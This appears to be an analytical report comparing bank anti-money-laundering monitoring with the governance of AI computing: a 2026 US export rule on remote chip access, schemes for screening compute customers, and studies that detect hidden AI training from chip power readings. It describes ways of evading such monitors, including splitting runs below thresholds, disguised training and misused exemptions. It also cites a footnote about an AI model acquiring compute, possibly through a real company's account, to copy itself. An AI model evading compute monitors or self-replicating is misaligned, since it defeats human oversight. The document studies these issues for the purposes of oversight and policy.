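The subsidiary is a restricted company because its ultimate parent is in China. The start-up isn't, but the rule can also cover customers that aren't restricted. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the control applies if a customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. So both rentals count, for a total of 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP.

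Minato is over the 12 million limit if BIS adds the two rentals together, but not if it considers each restricted client separately, because the figures are then about 9.5 million and 4.7 million. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found no clear answer in the rule, but another firm, WilmerHale, seems to assume a combined total in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

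Minato can't avoid the limit by moving the start-up to a second site in Nagoya if the two sites work together. BIS counts computing across "linked data centers", which it defines as facilities on a shared physical or digital network that pool resources, balance workloads and replicate data. This resembles the same-day rule for cash deposits.

A restricted company could also apparently stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators. In banking, that would be structuring, and FinCEN could find SARs about it from different banks in one database. A computing operator in one country has no comparable way to learn what the same customer rents in another.

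If Minato wants another 1,000 chips, the seller must find out about Minato's customers before shipping. BIS also expects the seller to obtain information about Minato's KYC checks, including whether restricted companies own or control any of the customers. The seller must keep those records and tell Minato that a later change of use may need authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

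If Minato refuses to provide the information, or doesn't have it, the seller has what export lawyers call a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before going ahead, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. "Knowledge" in export law already includes awareness of a high probability, and the presumption makes knowledge even easier to establish.

Banks have an easier time with ownership than computing suppliers do. Keller's bank could usually take her word about who owned the shop, but Minato's supplier has to treat missing information as a red flag. That gives sellers good reason to ask questions, but also to avoid customers whose answers are expensive to check.

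Minato has its own duties even if it buys nothing. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer of the chips, even if they don't move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including companies that took no part in the original export. If Minato's business with restricted companies grows past the limit, Minato needs a license for equipment it already has.

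To comply, Minato has to know about the start-up's client in Beijing. It has to ask, because workload classification can't identify the client. Training a model for Beijing produces the same power use and network traffic as training one for Singapore. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to renegotiate contracts so that customers must disclose whom they serve. Those customers may then have to change their own contracts, but someone at the end of the chain will still have to trust what they are told.

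#### Existing customers and exceptions

Data centers that already served restricted companies on a significant scale when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS didn't define "significant volume of compute power" for this purpose, although WilmerHale think it probably means the same 12 million TPP. An operator who misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which in practice could mean that the operator can't get more chips.

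The rule makes one notable exception, for "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the software that recommends items on a shopping site. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Because the exception depends on what the chips do, applying it requires evidence about workloads, which the rest of the rule mostly doesn't need. A recommender's traffic and load may look much like those of other AI systems, so the operator may have trouble noticing if a customer claims the exception and then uses a few hundred chips to train a chatbot.

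Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. They don't need one if the recipient has US headquarters or a US parent and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. These reports resemble CTRs because they depend on facts about the shipment and imply no suspicion. Malaysia may soon collect some figures itself. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centers there will have to disclose chip imports and power use.

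The data center control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so, as National Law Review points out, it doesn't by its terms cover computing rented from a data center in the United States. A company in Shenzhen may trigger the license requirement by renting 900 chips in Osaka, but wouldn't by renting the same number in Ohio. The 2024 proposal would have covered some of these US rentals because it applied to US providers and their foreign customers, though it would have required identification and reports instead of licenses.

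#### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS claims that part of this was already illegal under the 2023 rule. It reads that rule as requiring a license to export chips for a restricted company if the company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing. BIS now invites companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past arrangements contestable, and those assertions are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls.

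BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale sees BIS's support for the bill as a reason to doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, since it is hard to see why BIS would need the bill if it already had the power.

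The Treasury, FinCEN's parent department, had a large part in the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) It is unclear whether anyone at either body had bank monitoring in mind. The rule looks more like another duty of banks, refusing payments that involve people and companies on sanctions lists. To screen for sanctions, a bank mainly checks who the other party is and doesn't have to judge whether a payment looks odd.

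### What the schemes borrow, and whom they are for

The table compares the four schemes by the banking parts they copy.

| Scheme | Status | Identity check | Threshold | Suspicion report | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Proposal, 2023 | Large customers | Total operations | Customers who match a government profile | Entities of concern |
| Heim and colleagues | Proposal, 2024 | Large customers, foreign and domestic | Total operations | Records that help reveal suspected violations | Customers who break the rules |
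| Commerce Department | Proposed January 2024; not final when Trump revoked the 2023 order | Foreign customers | Large models, with an interim figure of 10^26 operations | None as such | Foreign customers or countries the department names |
| BIS | In force since November 19, 2026 | Customers of foreign data centers, their owners and some of their clients | 12 million aggregate TPP | None apparent | No covered supply without a license |

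The rules and proposals for computing cover the reporting of suspicions least. As the law firms describe the November rule, a supplier with doubts about a data center must resolve them, get a license or decline the sale. It doesn't appear to have any duty to tell BIS about the doubts, whereas a bank with similar doubts would file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Without that duty, a data center that three suppliers have turned away can approach a fourth, and BIS may never hear of it.

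Heim and colleagues point to laws that do require compute providers to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. That task is narrower than finding dangerous AI workloads, because the images are illegal in themselves and software can compare files with known examples. There is no such library of dangerous training runs, and training a model isn't illegal in itself. A provider required to report suspicious workloads would be closer to the position of Keller's bank.

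The banking evidence about KYC, ownership checks and fixed thresholds applies directly to a rule that companies must already follow. The evidence about alerts and SARs is relevant to what governments might adopt next, perhaps when they discover how much a threshold misses.

All four schemes are mainly for companies and states, and their checks assume a customer with a name, an owner and a headquarters. They mention AI systems that act on their own only in passing. Heim and colleagues list a worm-like AI system among the things a provider could disable. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that a customer might be an AI model trying to acquire more computing, for instance to copy itself, and suggest that providers verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. That check would stop a program that signs up under an invented name, but would do much less against one that uses the account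 of a real company, which has already passed KYC.

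## How alerts are generated and why most are false

Most alerts from banks' monitoring software are false. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) puts the share at 70 to 95 percent. Careless settings explain part of this, but a well-run bank would still get mostly false alerts, because launderers are rare among its customers and their payments often look ordinary. Forbidden AI training is also rare, so software that watches for it has the same difficulty.

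Redhead had worked on financial crime at HSBC for seven years. For the Swift Institute, a research sponsor linked to the payments network Swift, he combined published surveys with 63 interviews from 2020 with bank staff, regulators, law enforcement officers, software vendors and others.

### How a bank sets its rules

Banks usually feed payment records into the monitoring software in daily, weekly or monthly batches. Most of the software works by rules, which Redhead sorts into four groups:

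- excessive or unusual use of a service, such as cash machines or online banking
- odd patterns of deposits and withdrawals, including structuring and sudden activity in a dormant account
- odd patterns of transfers, such as money that moves on very quickly or comes back to where it started
- high-risk factors, such as payments to a high-risk country

Each rule needs numerical thresholds. Suppose the rule that caught Ruth Keller, the furniture seller, requires three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within seven days. Her deposits of $9,400, $8,900 and $9,700 match it. If the bank raised the minimum to $9,000, only two would count and the software would produce no alert. If the bank lowered it to $5,000, the software would catch more people like Keller, but it would also flag every pizzeria that deposits $6,000 in cash after each busy night.

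The bank can avoid flagging the pizzeria by dividing customers into segments and giving each segment its own thresholds. It might require five deposits from a restaurant before raising an alert, but only three from a furniture shop. Banks call a combination of rules, thresholds and segments a detection scenario. Some banks also compare each customer's activity with her own past activity or with that of similar customers. Keller's $26,000 wire abroad would then stand out even if thousands of other customers send such sums.

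Segments are often crude. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, complains in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that they typically depend on fixed facts such as a customer's industry, which the bank collected when the account opened and may not have updated. Two furniture shops can be in the same segment although one sells three sofas a week and the other supplies hotels. A threshold that suits the hotel supplier is too high for the small shop. The group recommends software that continually regroups customers by how they behave.

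Banks adjust these numbers in a process called tuning, typically every three, six or twelve months. They run the scenarios on old data and count how many alerts each one produces and how many of those were useful. They also examine cases on either side of a threshold. In the example, staff might review a sample of customers with deposits between $7,200 and $8,000, and lower the threshold if many of them look suspicious. The Wolfsberg Group doubts that such small changes reveal much. A customer who deposits $3,000 every day, for example, would go undetected at either threshold.

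Banks get little help with tuning from the authorities, who rarely tell them which patterns to look for or which of their reports proved useful. A bank therefore has no right answer to compare its settings with, and a specialist with long experience told Redhead that choosing settings can feel like "a shot in the dark". Practice also varies by country. US banks tend to run many scenarios with wide settings, while Swiss banks target theirs more narrowly. Even when a bank knows what it wants to change, a month of technical work can be followed by two or three months of internal approvals.

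Some banks barely tune their monitoring systems. Singapore's regulator found that many institutions had no schedule for reviewing their settings, and one vendor's specialist regularly visited medium-sized firms that had kept the "factory settings". Better management would help these firms. Any bank can get fewer alerts by raising its thresholds, but it then misses more crime. FinCEN has fined US banks for capping alerts at the number their staff could handle.

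### What the published rates measure

The banking industry calls the share of alerts that are false the "false-positive rate", whereas statisticians use that term for the share of innocent cases that a test flags. A bank that flags 1 in 200 innocent customers has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent in the statistical sense, even if 95 percent of its alerts are false.

Redhead took his range of 70 to 95 percent from figures published by consultancies and from his interviews, in which people most often said 80 to 90 percent. They put the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) at roughly 2 to 10 percent. Both figures seem to have stayed about the same for decades.

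The two shares don't have to add to 100 percent. Bank staff count an alert as false if they find the activity neither unusual nor suspicious. Some activity is unusual but doesn't justify a report, so the bank reviews the customer instead and may update her risk profile. If staff close 85 of 100 alerts as false and file SARs on 6, the other 9 belong to this middle group. The two ranges also combine estimates from different banks, so the ends of one needn't match the ends of the other.

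The share of alerts that lead to a report varies widely between lines of business. In a survey by the consultancy EY, which Redhead cites, it was 14 percent in retail banking, 5 percent for corporate customers, 1 percent in wealth management and 0.2 percent in capital markets. Two of Redhead's interviewees had seen 20 to 30 percent with ordinary software. The head of monitoring at one European institution credited frequent tuning for a rate above 30 percent. Redhead found no consistent data showing that this works elsewhere, and compliance staff doubted that large international banks could copy it.

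Alerts from front-office staff lead to a report much more often than the software's alerts do. Interviewees estimated the rate at 50 to 60 percent, and several law enforcement officers and regulators thought the resulting reports were also more useful. A cashier who has just watched Keller split her cash into three envelopes can rule out several innocent explanations before raising an alert. Staff presumably also refer only the cases they find strange, so their high rate doesn't mean that they find more crime than the software does.

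All these figures depend on what a bank's investigators decided. An alert counts as "false" if an investigator accepted an innocent explanation, and the investigator may have been wrong. Most of the figures are also interviewees' estimates or come from consultancies that advise banks on compliance. They are good enough to show that most alerts are false, but not to tell whether the share is 80 or 90 percent. The Wolfsberg Group adds that a ratio of alerts to reports measures quantity, not usefulness. A bank could quickly improve its ratio by reporting more doubtful cases.

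### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Let p be the share of cases that are guilty, s the share of guilty cases that the software flags, and f the false-positive rate in the statistical sense, which is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Then:

share of alerts that are true = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

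The top of the fraction is the guilty cases that the software flags. The bottom adds the innocent ones that it also flags.

In this hypothetical example, a bank has 10 million cases, of which 1 in 10,000 is guilty. Its software flags 80 percent of the guilty cases and 0.5 percent of the innocent ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones.

- There are 1,000 guilty cases, and the software flags 800 of them.
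- There are 9,999,000 innocent cases, and the software flags 49,995 of them.
- The bank gets 50,795 alerts, of which 800, or 1.6 percent, are true.

The software in this example classifies more than 99 percent of cases correctly, but staff have to close about 62 false alerts for every true one.

Catching more launderers would hardly raise the share of alerts that are true. If the software caught all 1,000, that share would rise only to 2.0 percent. Halving f instead would raise it to 3.1 percent. For 10 percent of alerts to be true, f would have to fall to about 0.07 percent, a seventh of its starting value, while the software still caught as many launderers as before.

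The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alert is true equal the odds that a random case is guilty, multiplied by s/f. In the example s/f is 160, so an alert is a strong signal that multiplies the odds of guilt by 160. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so after an alert they are still low, at 160 to 9,999.

The other way to improve the result is to monitor a riskier group, which raises p. If 1 case in 1,000 is guilty and the software performs equally well, 13.8 percent of alerts are true. This is the statistical argument for segments and risk profiles. In practice the gain is probably smaller because f rises too. Innocent customers in a high-risk group, such as currency exchanges, tend to have more unusual accounts than innocent pensioners.

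Banks report better results than the 1.6 percent in the example. Their p and f may differ from the illustrative ones, and they also apply a lower standard. The formula counts an alert as true only if the customer is guilty, but a bank does not count it as false if an investigator finds the activity unusual.

It is hard to write rules that lower f without also lowering s. Redhead says a bank can use either a few broad criteria, which catch a lot of innocent activity, or very detailed ones, which produce few alerts and probably miss a good deal of crime. He thinks the difficulty is inherent in the task, because banks know much more about what their customers normally do than about what laundering looks like. A single bank also sees only its own part of a scheme, and the payment that reveals the scheme may pass through a different bank.

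### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning can find patterns that nobody has written into a rule. In supervised learning, developers give the software past cases labeled, for example, "reported" or "closed", and it learns to predict the labels of new cases. Unsupervised learning groups similar cases without labels.

Banks have mostly added supervised learning to the rules they already had. The rules still produce the alerts, and a model then scores each one by how closely it resembles past alerts that led to reports. Staff handle the high-scoring alerts first, and some banks let the software close the lowest-scoring ones. In a 2018 industry survey that Redhead cites, 34 percent of financial institutions used new analytical methods against money laundering and another 35 percent were trying them out.

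Redhead's interviewees, who included vendors and compliance staff, thought that this approach could reduce false positives by 40 to 50 percent. It isn't entirely clear whether they meant the number of false alerts or their share of all alerts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are false. If the model removes half of the false alerts and none of the true ones, 450 of the remaining 550, or 82 percent, are false. To halve the false share to 45 percent, the model would have to remove more than 800 of the 900 false alerts. Redhead concludes that false positive rates would remain relatively high either way, and he calls most of the evidence anecdotal and hard to verify. Vendors also have an interest in a high estimate.

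A model that only scores existing alerts can't find a launderer the rules missed, because there is no alert to score. Some banks have therefore applied supervised learning directly to the payments. One experienced regulator told Redhead that this approach could be good at recognizing simple patterns from the early stages of laundering. Complex schemes are reportedly harder to detect, and new ones largely can't be detected because the past cases contain no examples of them.

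Unsupervised learning could in principle find new schemes. Early experiments did find unfamiliar groups of transactions, but someone still had to work out whether they were suspicious. A vendor's specialist expected the technique to find some crime that banks had been missing, and also "a whole new batch of False Positives". Regulators are wary of unsupervised models because they often make it difficult for a bank to explain why its software flagged a customer, or to get the same answer from the same data.

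Banks of every size have problems with their data. Large old banks have decades of records in incompatible systems, and new banks have clean records but too few of them.

### Learning from reports instead of crimes

Supervised learning has a deeper weakness in this field, because a bank rarely finds out who was laundering money. Victims of card fraud phone to complain, and staff can check whether a customer is the person on a sanctions list. But a European specialist told Redhead that launderers "don't leave a calling card". So the bank labels its past cases by whether it filed a report, which is the best substitute it has.

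Consider three furniture shops:

- Keller's shop is innocent. The bank reported it, so its label is "suspicious".
- A second shop launders drug money. A tired analyst accepted the owner's story about a clearance sale, so its label is "innocent".
- A third shop also launders money, in amounts that match no rule. Nobody at the bank has ever looked at it, and if the training data includes it at all, it counts as innocent.

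A model that learns from these cases will flag shops like Keller's and ignore shops like the other two. It will get a perfect score when the bank tests it against the bank's own records. So when a bank says its new model finds 95 percent of suspicious activity, it may mean that the model finds 95 percent of what the bank would have reported anyway.

The labels also depend on working conditions. Junior staff do much of the first review at speed, so a model trained on their decisions learns from rushed judgments. A former investigator told Redhead that the work was "like drinking from a fire hose", with managers focused on volume.

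A bank can estimate f but not s or p. Nearly all its customers are innocent, so the share of all cases that it flags closely approximates f. In the earlier example, that share is 0.508 percent and f is 0.5 percent. To calculate s, the bank would need to know how many launderers it has, including those it missed. A bank can therefore show that it flags fewer innocent customers much more easily than it can show that it catches more launderers.

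The Wolfsberg Group proposes adding labels from outside the automated system, such as cases that staff raised themselves and orders in which law enforcement demanded a customer's records. These can reveal crimes that the rules missed, but only if someone else noticed them. The group also wants banks and regulators to stop requiring a new model to reproduce every report that the old system led to. A model that must reproduce even the weak reports also has to keep many of the old false alerts, because the same broad rules produced both.

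### A screening procedure for AI training

A compute provider that looks for forbidden training faces the same choice between broad and narrow criteria. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a procedure with broad criteria to catch customers who split a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. The procedure uses only measurements that providers can already make.

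The provider begins by sorting workloads. If the customer declares that a workload is training, the provider records it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and how fast the computers exchange data with each other.

| Measurements at or above the limit | Classification |
|---|---|
| All three | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
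| None | Non-training |

Seferis and Fist suggest a screening limit of 10^24 total operations where the law requires a report at 10^26. The screening limit is lower because the provider needs to track the parts of a large run as well as the whole. Twenty jobs of 5 × 10^24 operations each would all go unnoticed under a limit of 10^26, even though they add up to 10^26.

Next, the provider adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data, and then both kinds together. If the combined total reaches the reporting threshold, or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer. Unlike the same-day rule for cash deposits, this check can cover many months and several providers. Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers identify their customers and share records with each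 other or with a regulator. They think this is manageable because fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs.

The proposed speed limit is meant to be low enough that a customer who obeys it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), and the model would be out of date by then. If such a model takes 10^26 operations, finishing in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 chips at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. Anyone who uses more chips than that for a single job would face an inspection, including a company that only runs a popular chatbot.

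The procedure flags innocent customers by design. A climate simulation may exceed the limit for data exchange, and a chatbot may exceed the limit for total operations. Exceeding any one of the three limits is enough to flag a workload, so each limit can add false alerts. If 2, 3 and 4 percent of innocent workloads exceeded the three limits respectively (invented figures), between 4 and 9 percent would be flagged, depending on how many exceeded more than one limit.

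Seferis and Fist accept these false alerts. They argue that if future models are dangerous, an unnecessary inspection is much less harmful than a missed training run, and they expect the burden to be tolerable because so few companies can afford frontier training. That argument is good for customers near 10^26 operations but weaker at the screening limit, which many more customers can reach. For example, the 758 H100 chips that exceed the limit in the November 2026 export rule would pass 10^24 operations in about 38 days at the same assumed speed.

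If regulators lowered the limits to keep up with better training methods, this would also put more innocent customers above them. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. If the screening limit fell at that rate, after two years it would be about 10^23 operations, which the same 758 chips would pass in four days.

Seferis and Fist didn't test the procedure on real workloads, and they give no false-positive rate. They argue case by case that each form of splitting they can think of would exceed one of the limits. Testing the procedure on existing public records of data-center workloads wouldn't establish how well it works, because Seferis and Fist point out that those records don't represent frontier training.

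### How well software recognizes training

Other researchers have tested software that recognizes training by its physical effects, such as power use, instead of its size alone. They have a big advantage over banks because they can create a correctly labelled example of training by training a model, whereas a bank can't launder money to create an example of laundering. But these examples are labelled only as "training", and no researcher has a comparable collection of training runs labelled "dangerous" or "forbidden".

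*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) cited 95 percent accuracy on records from a computing center at MIT, where nobody was trying to hide anything, but found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since measured that rate.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of graphics chip. Their classifier for detecting AI training used nine readings that the chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings reveal the customer's code or data. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, recognizing 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises they devised, when the classifier hadn't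 seen the particular disguise before.

When the classifier labeled a run as training, it was right 97.4 percent of the time. But 867 of the runs, about 62 percent, were training. Hidden training would be much rarer among customers who have declared a different use, so a provider shouldn't expect its alerts to be right as often.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, got a much lower false-positive rate by observing each run for longer, a full day, with a simulated power meter for a whole data center. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per run, they missed 13 percent of training runs in the hardest case they found. The table applies the formula to both sets of results and to the illustrative bank.

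| | s | f | True alerts if 1 case in 100 is guilty | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.9% | 3.06% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Illustrative bank | 80% | 0.5% | 62% | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham, hardest case | 87% | 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |

The classifier with 98.2 percent accuracy does worse than the bank in every column because its false-positive rate is six times higher. The simulated meter does far better, although it misses more training than that classifier does. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the studies define a case differently and the meter has only worked in a simulation. But a provider that wants few false alerts should give much more weight to f than to headline accuracy.

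Rahman and Tajdari point out that the operator can choose where to set the alert threshold. They expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting that catches every training run, and a provider to prefer one that does not disturb paying customers. Banks and their supervisors have the same disagreement.

#### Unfamiliar innocent work

The false-positive rate also depends on which innocent workloads the researchers included. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Their classifier told the three apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that weren't in its training data. A second version, whose training data also included disguised training runs, detected more of them.

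Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried both versions on new recordings from the same type of chip. A chip running a chatbot reads the prompt before it generates the reply, and the second version mistook every recording of prompt reading for training. The original version did so for only 2.4 percent of them, but it completely missed one run of hidden training that the second version caught. Neither error was visible in the published accuracy. Kimpson's sensor and sampling differed somewhat from the original study's, which may explain part of the result, but the workloads of a provider's customers would also differ from those in the original study.

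Kimpson's own method uses no examples of training. He recorded how the chip's power supply behaved during permitted work and flagged anything different. Redhead similarly says that banks can notice a departure from a customer's normal behavior more easily than they can recognize a crime. Kimpson's method found all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of test recordings, typically within three seconds, and produced one false alert in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

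That rate is less certain than it sounds because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour generating replies. No false alerts occurred while it was generating replies, but so short a test can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alert per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day from 10,000 chips, if each had its own sensor and the alerts were independent.

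An alert from this method means only that the chip did something the customer hadn't declared. It may have been training or a new scientific simulation. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings of permitted work, the software flagged all the prompt reading. The same would happen whenever a customer launched a new product and forgot to update its declaration. Permitted work also changed from day to day. In a rougher check, the software had recordings from only one day and flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

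All the physical measurements come from small machines. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Rahman and Tajdari went up to eight chips and 70 billion parameters. A frontier training run is far larger and may be easier to recognize, because so many chips must constantly exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips harder to hide than training on one, and detected it at least 99.6 percent of the time on machines with up to eight chips. It is unknown whether innocent work at frontier scale is equally easy to recognize, and the companies that could supply the recordings needed to find out are largely the ones a regulator would want to monitor.

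## Why banks report more than they suspect

When an investigator can't explain an alert away, the bank has to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Regulators can fine the bank millions of dollars if it doesn't report a launderer whom the police later catch, while reporting an innocent customer takes only the time needed to write the report. Banks therefore have good reason to report customers they barely suspect, a practice regulators call defensive filing. Compute providers would have the same reason to over-report if a government fined them for missing dangerous workloads.

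### The filing decision

A bank that wants to keep its costs down should file a report when

q × F > c

Here q is the probability that the case is criminal and that the authorities later punish the bank for not reporting it, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing.

Suppose a report costs $100 to write. If the fine is $100,000, filing is worthwhile whenever q is above 1 in 1,000. If the fine is $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. A bank facing the larger fine should report Ruth Keller, the furniture seller, even if it is almost certain that her cash came from a clearance sale.

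The probability q is much smaller than the chance that the customer is guilty, because most omissions are never discovered. If 1 in 100 such customers is guilty, and the authorities punish 1 in 50 of the omissions that involve a guilty customer, q is 0.02 percent. The expected penalty for closing the case is then $20 with the smaller fine and $2,000 with the larger one. The bank files only in the second case, even though its opinion of the customer is the same in both.

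This rule simplifies a model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* by the economist Előd Takáts (2006), later published in a law and economics journal (Takáts 2011). The rule treats q as fixed, but in the model q depends on how hard the authorities investigate, which depends on what banks report. The rule also simplifies how fines work. Regulators usually punish a bank for a defective monitoring program, not for one missing report, although Takáts argues that in practice they test a program by whether it caught the cases that later look suspicious. More than one agency can also punish the same failure. Takáts cites industry opinion that, after AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in 2004, banks worried about how many different authorities could pursue them.

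The cost c doesn't include the harm a needless report does to people outside the bank. Investigators have to read it, and an innocent customer ends up in a police database. This happened to Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, when a false report named him as a possible money launderer.

### How a higher fine can produce less information

In Takáts's model, a bank handles a single transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer and get a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. The authorities see only whether the bank reported, decide how hard to investigate, and fine the bank if they prosecute laundering that it didn't report.

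Two of his assumptions matter most. The first is that the bank can't tell the authorities how suspicious it is, because a short report can't convey everything its staff know. The second is that the authorities can't check this afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct what the staff knew at the time. The authorities can therefore punish the bank for failing to report a launderer, but not for filing a report it never believed in.

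Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. The real share of laundering is far lower, but this one keeps the numbers simple.

- The signal is high for 90 of the launderers and 90 of the innocent customers, so half of these 180 transfers are laundering.
- The signal is low for 10 launderers and 810 innocent customers, so about 1.2 percent of these 820 transfers are laundering.

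The authorities choose the probability I of finding out the truth about a transfer. An investigation costs them k × I², so certainty is much more expensive than a quick look. If a successful prosecution is worth B to society, the best choice is I = (probability of laundering) × B / 2k. With B at $100,000 and k at $50,000, I equals the probability of laundering.

If the bank reports only the high signals, the authorities investigate reported transfers with a 50 percent chance of success and unreported ones with a 1.2 percent chance. They prosecute about 45 of the 100 launderers. If the bank reports either none or all of the 1,000 transfers, every transfer looks equally likely to be laundering, at 10 percent, and the authorities prosecute 10 launderers.

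The fine determines which of these happens. Suppose monitoring costs the bank $50 per transfer and a report costs $100. The fine must then be at least $62,000 for the bank to monitor rather than risk being caught. It must also be low enough that the bank doesn't report low-signal transfers too. Under the filing rule, reporting those becomes worthwhile once the fine exceeds about $672,000, because q is about 0.015 percent (the 1.2 percent chance of laundering times the 1.2 percent chance that an investigation succeeds).

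| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Launderers prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very low | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 10 |
| $62,000 to $672,000 | Monitors and reports high signals | 180 | 45 |
| Above $672,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

With the highest fines, the bank spends $150,000 on monitoring and reports, and the authorities catch no more launderers than they would with no reports. Takáts therefore ranks very high fines below no fines, and advises a government that is unsure of the right level to err on the low side. He calls the rise and fall of prosecutions as fines increase an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up.

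When fines are a little too low, the model has no stable outcome, at least if both sides choose a single course of action instead of acting at random. If the bank starts monitoring, the authorities pay less attention to transfers it hasn't reported, so it is less likely to face a fine and has less reason to monitor. If it stops, the authorities go back to looking at all transfers, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to monitor again.

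The jump from 180 reports to 1,000 happens because only two signals are allowed. A real investigator has many degrees of suspicion, so a bank facing rising fines would presumably report increasingly weak cases, and the reports would lose value gradually.

#### More serious crimes and better detection

Surprisingly, Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Suppose the greater harm makes each prosecution worth $150,000 instead of $100,000. The authorities then investigate harder, including transfers that nobody reported, so a bank that omits a report is more likely to be fined. The fine above which the bank reports everything drops from $672,000 to about $448,000, so a fine of $600,000, which used to work well, is now too high. Takáts therefore considers the increases in fines after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an understandable mistake.

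Better detection raises the upper limit. If the signal is right 95 percent of the time instead of 90, fewer launderers produce low signals, and the limit rises to almost $3 million. A bank with good software can close more cases than one that has to worry about every customer because its software can barely tell them apart.

#### The remedies

The obvious remedy is a lower fine. Takáts also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank that has been reporting well. This would reduce the pressure to file while letting supervisors keep the power to fine.

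His most unusual suggestion is to charge banks for each report. Every needless report makes all the others a little less informative, but that harm doesn't fall on the bank that files it. In the example, if the fine were $1 million and the government couldn't lower it, a $50 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150 and the upper limit to just over $1 million. The bank would go back to reporting only the high signals. The fee doesn't need to raise revenue to change each bank's decision, so the government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole.

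A fee also helps when monitoring is expensive and reports are cheap, because a fine high enough to make the bank monitor may also make it report everything. In that case, no fine alone gives the right result. In the example, this happens once monitoring costs more than $720 per transfer, 7.2 times the cost of a report. Software that writes reports automatically makes the problem worse, and Takáts expected that falling reporting costs might require higher fees.

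### Evidence that banks file defensively

Takáts compared his model with US figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, then by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed.

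In 2005 FinCEN wrote with concern that financial institutions seemed increasingly convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

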